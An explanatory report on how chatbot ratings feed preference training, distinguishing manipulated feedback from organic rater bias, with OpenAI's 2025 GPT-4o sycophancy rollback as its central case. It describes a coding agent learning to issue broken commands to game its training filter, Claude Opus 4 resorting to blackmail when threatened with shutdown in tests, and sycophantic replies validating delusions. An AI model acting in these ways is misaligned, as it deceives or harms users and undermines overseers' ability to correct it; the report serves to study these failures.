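# Manipulated user feedback and organic rater bias in AI preference data

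## How ratings and comparisons become training data

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of answering. In post-training, developers shape how it answers, partly with examples of good responses and partly with preference data. Preference data records which AI responses people approved of or preferred. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters these records, whether a user, a paid worker or a member of the public voting on a website. The best-known method of training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

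Preference data can teach a model bad behavior in two ways. Honest raters may reward the wrong things, for instance by preferring a response that flatters them to one that corrects them, or someone may submit ratings in order to change the model. The resulting models can look much the same, so an investigator who wants to tell the causes apart has to know how ratings become training data and what information about each rating the developer keeps.

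### Three sources of ratings

The most familiar ratings come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. Users write the prompts and decide which replies to rate, so the data cover only the replies that moved someone to click. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that about 0.1% of the messages from the company's chatbot received a heart, the "Love" reaction. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a friendly way to end a conversation.

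A user account usually identifies this kind of rater, but the feedback may not stay linked to the account for long. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. Google similarly keeps reviewed feedback and the surrounding conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the account, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. This separation protects users, but someone who later examines only the training set may be unable to tell whether forty ratings came from forty people or from one.

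Developers also pay people to compare responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The developer chooses the prompts, which come from annotators or from logs of real use, and gives the labellers written guidelines. Each labeller has a worker account because they have to be paid. The developer can also send one item to several labellers. In an earlier Meta project on the public chatbot BlenderBot 3, described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), the researchers had three crowdworkers judge each message and took the majority view. Developers can seldom check users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way, because usually only one user saw the reply.

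Public votes make up the third source. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes how visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and rank them. The site picks the models, and the votes feed a public ranking. Researchers also train models on conversations collected there. Identification is weakest here because the site has traditionally let people vote without an account, which leaves little more than a browser session and a network address to identify them.

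### The path of one rating

Han and colleagues documented each step from a user's click to an updated model. A user reacts by holding a finger on a reply and picking the heart. Each training example contains up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. A reply that the user liked but did not react to is therefore labelled 0. The team assembled a million examples and, because hearts are rare, over-sampled those with hearts until they made up a tenth of the set.

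The next step is filtering. Users tend not to reward refusals, even proper ones, so the Meta data was biased against safe behaviour. The team tried to remove the offending examples with a safety classifier, saw little improvement, and eventually left adversarial examples in the data, relying on a separate safety score to offset them. Xu and colleagues filtered by user instead. They trained a model on part of the BlenderBot feedback, used it to predict the rest, and dropped any user who disagreed with the predictions too often. This rule will remove honest users with unusual judgment as well as malicious ones. Filtering raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, and adding about 23,000 labels from crowdworkers brought it to 89.2%.

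The surviving records train a reward model, which scores responses to guide the chatbot's training. Meta's version estimated the probability that a reply would receive a heart. During training, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring one was used in the next update. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version.

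The team then randomly assigned real users to the three versions. With the heaviest weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Presumably no user wanted this. The model learned the habit because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to earn a heart in the training data, as people tended to click when a conversation was ending.

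According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores responses with a set of reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. That update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as another reward signal.

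### From comparisons to scores

A heart is a yes-or-no label, which a model can learn to predict directly. A comparison shows only that one response beat another, and getting from there to a score takes a formula. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

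Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Conversely, if raters prefer A 60% of the time, then A scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher than B. Only the difference matters, since adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this "a useful approximation of human preferences". It is approximate because it assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that disagreement among raters is noise around it.

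The developer trains the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 60 choose A. The best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Now suppose one person adds ten votes for A through fake accounts made to look like independent people. A then has 70 of 110 votes, and the difference grows to ln(70/40), or about 0.56. Ten sincere newcomers who chose A would have had the same effect, because the calculation doesn't take into account why a rater chose A.

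With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the chatbot to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where x is a prompt and y a response that the new model writes to it. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved. For each response the new model writes, one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then averages. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the chatbot may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

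The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. If a response scores 0.405 higher than its rival, a β of 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, and a β of 0.1 multiplies them by about 58. A mild majority preference among raters can therefore lead the model to produce the preferred response almost every time.

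### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution can be rearranged to calculate the scores from the ideal model's probabilities. A response's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so that term cancels. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the chatbot on pairs. Training on a pair raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order.

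DPO needs pairs of responses, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains on these single labels. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. A thumbs-up pushes the model to make that response more likely than the starting model did, and a thumbs-down pushes it to make the response less likely. Both changes are measured against how far the model has drifted overall, which serves as the reference point, and the push fades once a response is well past it. Developers can weight good and bad labels differently, which helps when one kind is scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match DPO with up to 90%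 fewer positive examples.

Neither method produces a separate scoring model that an investigator could test. Anyone who has both the starting model and the trained one can still recover the implied scores by comparing the probabilities they assign.

### Signals that users give without rating anything

Some products also learn from what people do with a response. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from the open-source project RLinf, describes a simple record of this kind. Its plugin reports "accepted=True" when a programmer presses Tab to accept suggested code, and "accepted=False" when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the programmer makes some other edit.

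The code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model on which suggestions users accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. In the paper's simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, so the model learns to show one only when p exceeds 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

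By March 2026 the company was training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours from user behaviour to a new version. The company tracks measures such as whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Filtering the data can itself distort training. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never count against it. They fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

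Other developers also train on their customers' behaviour. In March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on interactions with its coding assistant Copilot on individual plans unless users opted out. These interactions include suggestions that users accepted or modified, as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to train its models. It also states in its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* that if users who have opted out of training rate a single response, the entire conversation may still be used for training.

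### Why developers use a noisy channel

One reason to train on user feedback is that users are the people the product is for. Paid annotators follow rules that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' judgments may not match what ordinary users care about. Another reason is that single good-or-bad labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than comparisons, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out. Cursor's engineers add that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

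Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from the reward model that predicts hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that real users gave. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. These results are good evidence that the model measures what people click on, but weaker evidence that the clicks track quality. The same team found that the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

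Xu and colleagues tested users' likes and dislikes more directly by asking crowdworkers to judge messages with and without such feedback. The workers called 89.7% of the liked messages good, against 82.5% of messages with no feedback, so a like only modestly raised the chance that workers would call a message good. Dislikes were more informative, since workers called only 38.4% of the messages marked as off topic good. But they also called 53.2% of those marked as nonsensical good, disagreeing with users on more than half of these complaints.

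People also give feedback in words, as when they write "great job" or "that's wrong" in their next message. Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in just over a hundred real conversations from Chatbot Arena and from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT models. In longer conversations, more than half of these turns contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare, and in the Arena data many of the prompts that drew it were attempts at jailbreaking, which means coaxing a model past its safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

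They then trained two small models on this kind of feedback, using KTO to encourage the praised responses and discourage the criticised ones. After training on the Arena feedback, Vicuna-7b's score stayed at 6.09 on a test of short questions but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder test drawn from real requests. Mistral-7B, trained on the WildChat feedback, improved on both tests.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be of much use. They gave AI models flawed responses to repair, once with the user's complaint and once without it. When the complaints came from real conversations, including them raised the share of repaired flaws from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They then took the cases in which only the version written with the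 complaint fixed the flaw, and asked a stronger AI model which version was better. It picked the repaired version in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. They argue that earlier studies underrated user feedback by relying on AI judges that reward style and overlook the repair.

The argument is persuasive for complaints that come with an explanation, but less so for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiment excluded praise and set aside about half of the real complaints as matters of personal taste. When the large model was told only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, its success rate on artificially damaged responses rose only from 86.3% to 89.7%. The automated check of whether a real complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators. The experiment also tested immediate repairs and involved no training,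 so the poor results that Liu and colleagues got from training may have causes other than the judge.

Even so, the finding complicates any attempt to clean up preference data. If AI judges tend to miss the errors that users catch, a developer who removes ratings an AI judge disagrees with will lose some of the most valuable ones along with the dishonest ones.

### Four kinds of rater conduct

Organic rater bias is a systematic tilt in ratings from people who are not trying to change the model. The hearts on Meta's goodbyes are an example. The praise for jailbroken responses is most likely another, because those users wanted the next reply in their own conversation. Their words become a rating only if a developer later mines the chat for feedback.

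Manipulated feedback consists of ratings that people submit to change a model's behaviour or ranking, regardless of what they think of the response. It may come from one person, an organised group or a program that runs many fake accounts. It differs from organic bias in the rater's aim, which logs do not record. A user who likes flattery and a saboteur who wants the model to flatter can leave identical entries, with the same conversation, reply and rating. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the timing of the ratings, the accounts behind them or messages in which people planned them.

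Cheating for pay means submitting careless, invented or machine-written judgments to earn money, without caring how the model turns out. It can damage a model as badly as sabotage does, but the kind of damage depends on the shortcut the rater uses to save time, such as always choosing the longer answer.

In an open campaign, many real users publicly agree to press for a change they sincerely want. For example, users of a chatbot might agree on a forum to give a thumbs-down to every reply from a new version until the company brings back the old one. Like manipulators, they intend to change the model, and some of the replies they mark down may be good. But each account belongs to a real person, and anyone can read the plan. Better detection cannot settle whether a developer should discount these ratings or listen to them, because that depends on whose wishes the model ought to follow.

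## What OpenAI reported about the April 2025 GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update is the best-known case of a developer linking a chatbot's bad behaviour to user ratings. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from two OpenAI posts, a short one on 29 April 2025 and a longer one on 2 May.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected people to notice little difference. In release notes quoted by BGR, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, changes to when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The Decoder (2025) said at the time that the company had, as usual, provided no official changelog.

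Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects some of the replies that users reported soon after the update. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When a user described giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." On 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

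OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

On 22 April, two days before the April update was released, Crouse reported in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (2025) that users found GPT-4o too eager to please after an update on 27 March. According to BGR, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" when he promised fixes. The reward signal that OpenAI later discussed was new in the April update, so it may have made the flattery worse, but it cannot explain why people were already complaining in March and early April.

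### OpenAI's explanation

In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a normal part of training.

In its second post, OpenAI explained that it develops many small changes to training, often tests them separately, and then combines them into one updated model. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and to the freshness of the data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not specify what the primary signal measures.

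An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes could add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.25 lower than a candid one, and each of three changes adds 0.1 to the flattering reply's score. The candid reply still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher and training starts to favour it. A team that tested the changes one at a time would have seen the candid reply score higher in every test.

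OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw". The word "amplifying" leaves open the possibility that the shift began elsewhere. OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Later accounts left out much of this caution. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) attributed the problem to the thumbs buttons alone, qualified only by the word "seemed". Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had given more weight to user satisfaction, which is a reasonable reading, but OpenAI has not published the weights. Meta's researchers, by contrast, published the weight that hearts had in each version of their chatbot.

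Georgetown Law quotes two remarks by OpenAI staff that complicate the account. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, told users on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated their feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". McLaughlin's remark matters more here, because a badly written system message can make a model flatter users without any ratings. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair. OpenAI says that editing it quickly removed much of the harm, but that doesn't prove that the original wording caused the harm, since an instruction not to flatter could also suppress a habit learned in training.

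Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, gave a different explanation. According to The Decoder's summary, he said developers had deliberately used RLHF to train ChatGPT to flatter people because users reacted badly to honest analyses of their personalities. This might help explain why the model was already flattering users before April. But it is one person's account, and OpenAI's posts describe the excessive flattery as unintended.

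The most direct way to find out how much each change contributed to the sycophancy would be to retrain the update several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure how sycophantic each version was. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Its posts also did not disclose how many ratings went into the new signal, how many accounts they came from, or how often users gave a thumbs-up to flattering replies. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's second post, was surprised that the company had collected the ratings for a couple of years but appeared to be using them in this way for the first time. If so, it had little experience of how they would affect a model.

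Neither post mentions or rules out the possibility that someone submitted ratings to change the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published in August with its next major model, describes the rollback and the edit to the system prompt, but it does not mention manipulation or replace the early assessment with a final one. Georgetown Law published a list of open questions about the incident, covering who approved the release, what the internal tests found and what the company had known, but did not ask who had submitted the ratings. These omissions are weak evidence that no manipulation occurred, because OpenAI never described checking for it.

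### Why the review did not stop the release

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the new model before its general release. Offline evaluations tested it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations tested mainly for direct harms that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one.

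The offline evaluations generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test also looked good, but it was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users' ratings favour agreeable replies, a model trained partly on those ratings will do well on a test that counts them again. The test therefore could not establish whether users liked the model for good reasons.

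Only the staff who tried the model by hand sensed a problem, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, wrote that there are hundreds of signals to check before such a release and that odd models are common during development. Testers can find it hard to identify what is off or to trust their own unease. OpenAI had to weigh a vague complaint against good metrics, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

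A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, gave a less forgiving account. According to the summary, a version known internally as "HH" did best in A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. If the newspaper is right, staff had identified the sycophancy before the release, and the company's post understated their warning. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user data than to the judgment of people who had examined the model.

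The reported return visits also matter because a company that chooses among candidate versions by how often users come back lets users' tastes shape the model, even if it never trains on their ratings. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from training would therefore not remove all the influence of users' preference for flattery.

### What OpenAI changed

In an April post, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback, to revise its training techniques, and to let users choose among several personalities. In a May post, it said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. These measures address the problem of honest users rewarding the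 wrong things and a release review that relied too much on their feedback, but OpenAI did not promise in either post to check the accounts that submitted the ratings.

Outsiders could confirm only part of OpenAI's account. Georgetown Law pointed out that, by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

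OpenAI's promise to announce updates is easier to check. Its *Model Release Notes* now describe even small changes in tone, such as a March 2026 update that cut back on teasers like "You'll never believe…". They also record that on 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced it was rolling back a version of another model, o4-mini, that was meant to improve the length of responses. It had released that version less than a week earlier, and automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. But automated monitoring helps only with faults that a company already knows how to measure, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

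### Measuring sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real traffic and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering 0.040. OpenAI also sampled responses from early A/B tests with real users and found that GPT-5's were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users than the latest GPT-4o's.

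This is a large improvement, and the sample from real use makes it more convincing than the test set alone would. But OpenAI made the comparison with that summer's GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn, so the figures do not measure how much the April update raised sycophancy. OpenAI also did not say whether the same grader produced both the training scores and the test scores. If it did, the model may have achieved some of the gain by learning what that grader penalises.

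According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update that helped the model recognise distress and respond with care. The update reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities that month because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a user campaign to keep it.

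Comparable figures for 2026 are harder to find. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a heading for hallucinations in cases flagged by users but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy under another name or without publishing the results. Its revised Model Spec still addresses the subject. As Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the spec warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people in the cases they did not anticipate. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reported that Reddit users disagreed about whether ChatGPT had become less sycophantic.

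Anthropic has measured sycophancy in its own chatbot by the kind of advice people were asking for. In a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026, it reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. The percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, which describe individual responses and use a different definition of sycophancy. But they suggest that an average over all conversations can hide a high rate in the personal ones, where flattery may do the most harm.

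### Tracing a habit to a reward signal

A year after the rollback, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company found the cause of a trivial fault. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures frequently in their metaphors. OpenAI had not published this kind of investigation for GPT-4o.

After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, staff counted its verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since that model's launch. They did not find the source until GPT-5.4, when they sorted ChatGPT's responses by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as all other responses.

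The Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which asked for playful language and could have explained some of this, so the team looked at training. They compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written during reinforcement learning with others written for the same task, so a difference in subject matter could not explain a gap in scores. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

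The model also mentioned goblins when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the training that rewarded it. It also found many creature words in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen responses. OpenAI described a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more of the model's responses, some of those responses become training examples, and the next round of training strengthens the habit.

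OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even without that personality. The published evidence therefore doesn't include a clean test showing that a model trained without the signal loses the habit. The case that the signal caused the habit is still strong, because three separate records support it: responses sorted by personality, reward scores for matched responses, and word counts over the course of training.

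Unwanted model behavior can come from sources other than rewards. In 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company has since linked this behavior to internet text about evil AI as well as to its own training methods. An investigator who looked only at preference data would have missed the internet text.

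If OpenAI kept the scores from the April 2025 update, it could apply the goblin method by comparing flattering and candid replies to the same prompt to see which the thumbs signal favoured. Someone would first have to judge which replies were flattering, because flattery is harder to count than a word. The comparison could show that the signal rewarded flattery. But in the goblin case OpenAI traced the behaviour to a reward it had designed itself, whereas the thumbs signal came from people outside the company, and reward scores don't show who those people were or what they wanted.

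## How ordinary preferences for agreement are amplified in training

Users could have biased the GPT-4o ratings without any of them intending to change the model. This would require people to rate agreeable replies more highly than the replies deserve, and training to turn that bias into model behaviour. There is evidence for both steps. But people's preference for agreement is smaller and less consistent than popular accounts of sycophancy suggest, and counting votes is not enough to tell whether training will amplify it.

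### How strongly people favour agreement

Early evidence came from paid raters' helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described each pair of responses by 23 features, including whether a response matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which one the rater chose. The model predicted the choice correctly in 71.3% of comparisons not used to fit it, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held equal, raters tended to prefer the response that matched the user's beliefs.

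Later experiments measured how people react when a chatbot takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,405 people in the United States for the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

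Participants showed organic rater bias, rating replies that took their side about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source of those replies more and said they were more likely to return. Yet the same replies left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Many described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they probably thought they were rewarding good advice.

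The comparison somewhat exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was harsh. Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to their 2025 preprint of the same title. A tactful correction might have earned better ratings. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

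Agreement is also often deserved, and a rater who prefers it when the user is right shows no bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three public datasets. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was justified and how far each response validated it. The table shows how often the response raters preferred was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative.

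| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. When the user's claim was wrong, results differed across the datasets. For refuted claims about moral or interpersonal matters, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

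So the preference for agreement depends on who rates, what they rate and what the developer asks them to judge. But a reward model can learn to favor agreement itself even from deserved high ratings, because agreement and high ratings will usually go together if users are right most of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train models on the comparisons to test it.

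### From a preference to a change in behaviour

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when a preference for agreement changes a model. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and sort the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

Their starting point is the ideal solution from the first section, in which training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. It is easier here to write s for 1/β, so that a larger s means stronger optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues call this strength β, the reverse of the earlier convention.) Let g be any measurable trait of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user. Their first theorem is that

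change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(s × r)) / average of exp(s × r)

where the covariance and the average on the right run over the responses that the starting model would write. The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to have higher values of exp(s × r), a quantity that rises steeply with the score. Training therefore makes a trait more common when the starting model's highest-scoring responses already have more than their share of it. Optimisation does not create the association, which comes from the reward model.

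For agreement, which a response either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / average of exp(s × r)

Here p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, M₁ is the average of exp(s × r) among agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average among correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or correct, and close to zero when it almost always does one or the other. If the model almost always corrects a particular factual error, there are few agreeing responses for training to promote.

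When optimisation is weak, whether training makes the model agree more or less depends only on the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. A positive gap makes the model agree more.

The reward gap comes from the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, Shapira and colleagues find the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing one and convert it to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). They measure rater bias by averaging these log-odds over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, this average equals the reward gap.

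Real raters will not fit the formula exactly, so the measure of bias and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the measure of bias is +0.316 and the reward gap is −0.066. They also prove that a large enough bias still guarantees a positive gap if the reward model's predictions on these pairs are close enough to the raters' real choices.

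The bias toward agreement favours whatever the user believes, so it has no political direction. It can reward agreement both with people who think a policy is a disaster and with people who think it is a triumph. Balancing the dataset between the two groups will not remove it.

### A worked example

Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time, close to the rates in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when ties are excluded. If all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies share another, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

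If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.405s), which is 1.5 to the power s. At s = 2, the odds are multiplied by 2.25 to give 0.96, so the model agrees about 49% of the time. At s = 5, they are multiplied by 7.6 to give 3.25, and the model agrees about 76% of the time. At s = 10, agreement reaches 96%.

The theorem gives the same answer. At s = 2, M₁ is 2.25, and M₀ is 1 if the correcting replies score zero. The average of exp(s × r) is 0.3 × 2.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.375. The change is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.25 / 1.375, or 19 percentage points.

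The raters' opinions stay the same throughout. Four in ten still prefer the correction at s = 10, when the model hardly ever offers one. The result also depends heavily on the starting model. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same ratings would have raised agreement to about 7% at s = 5.

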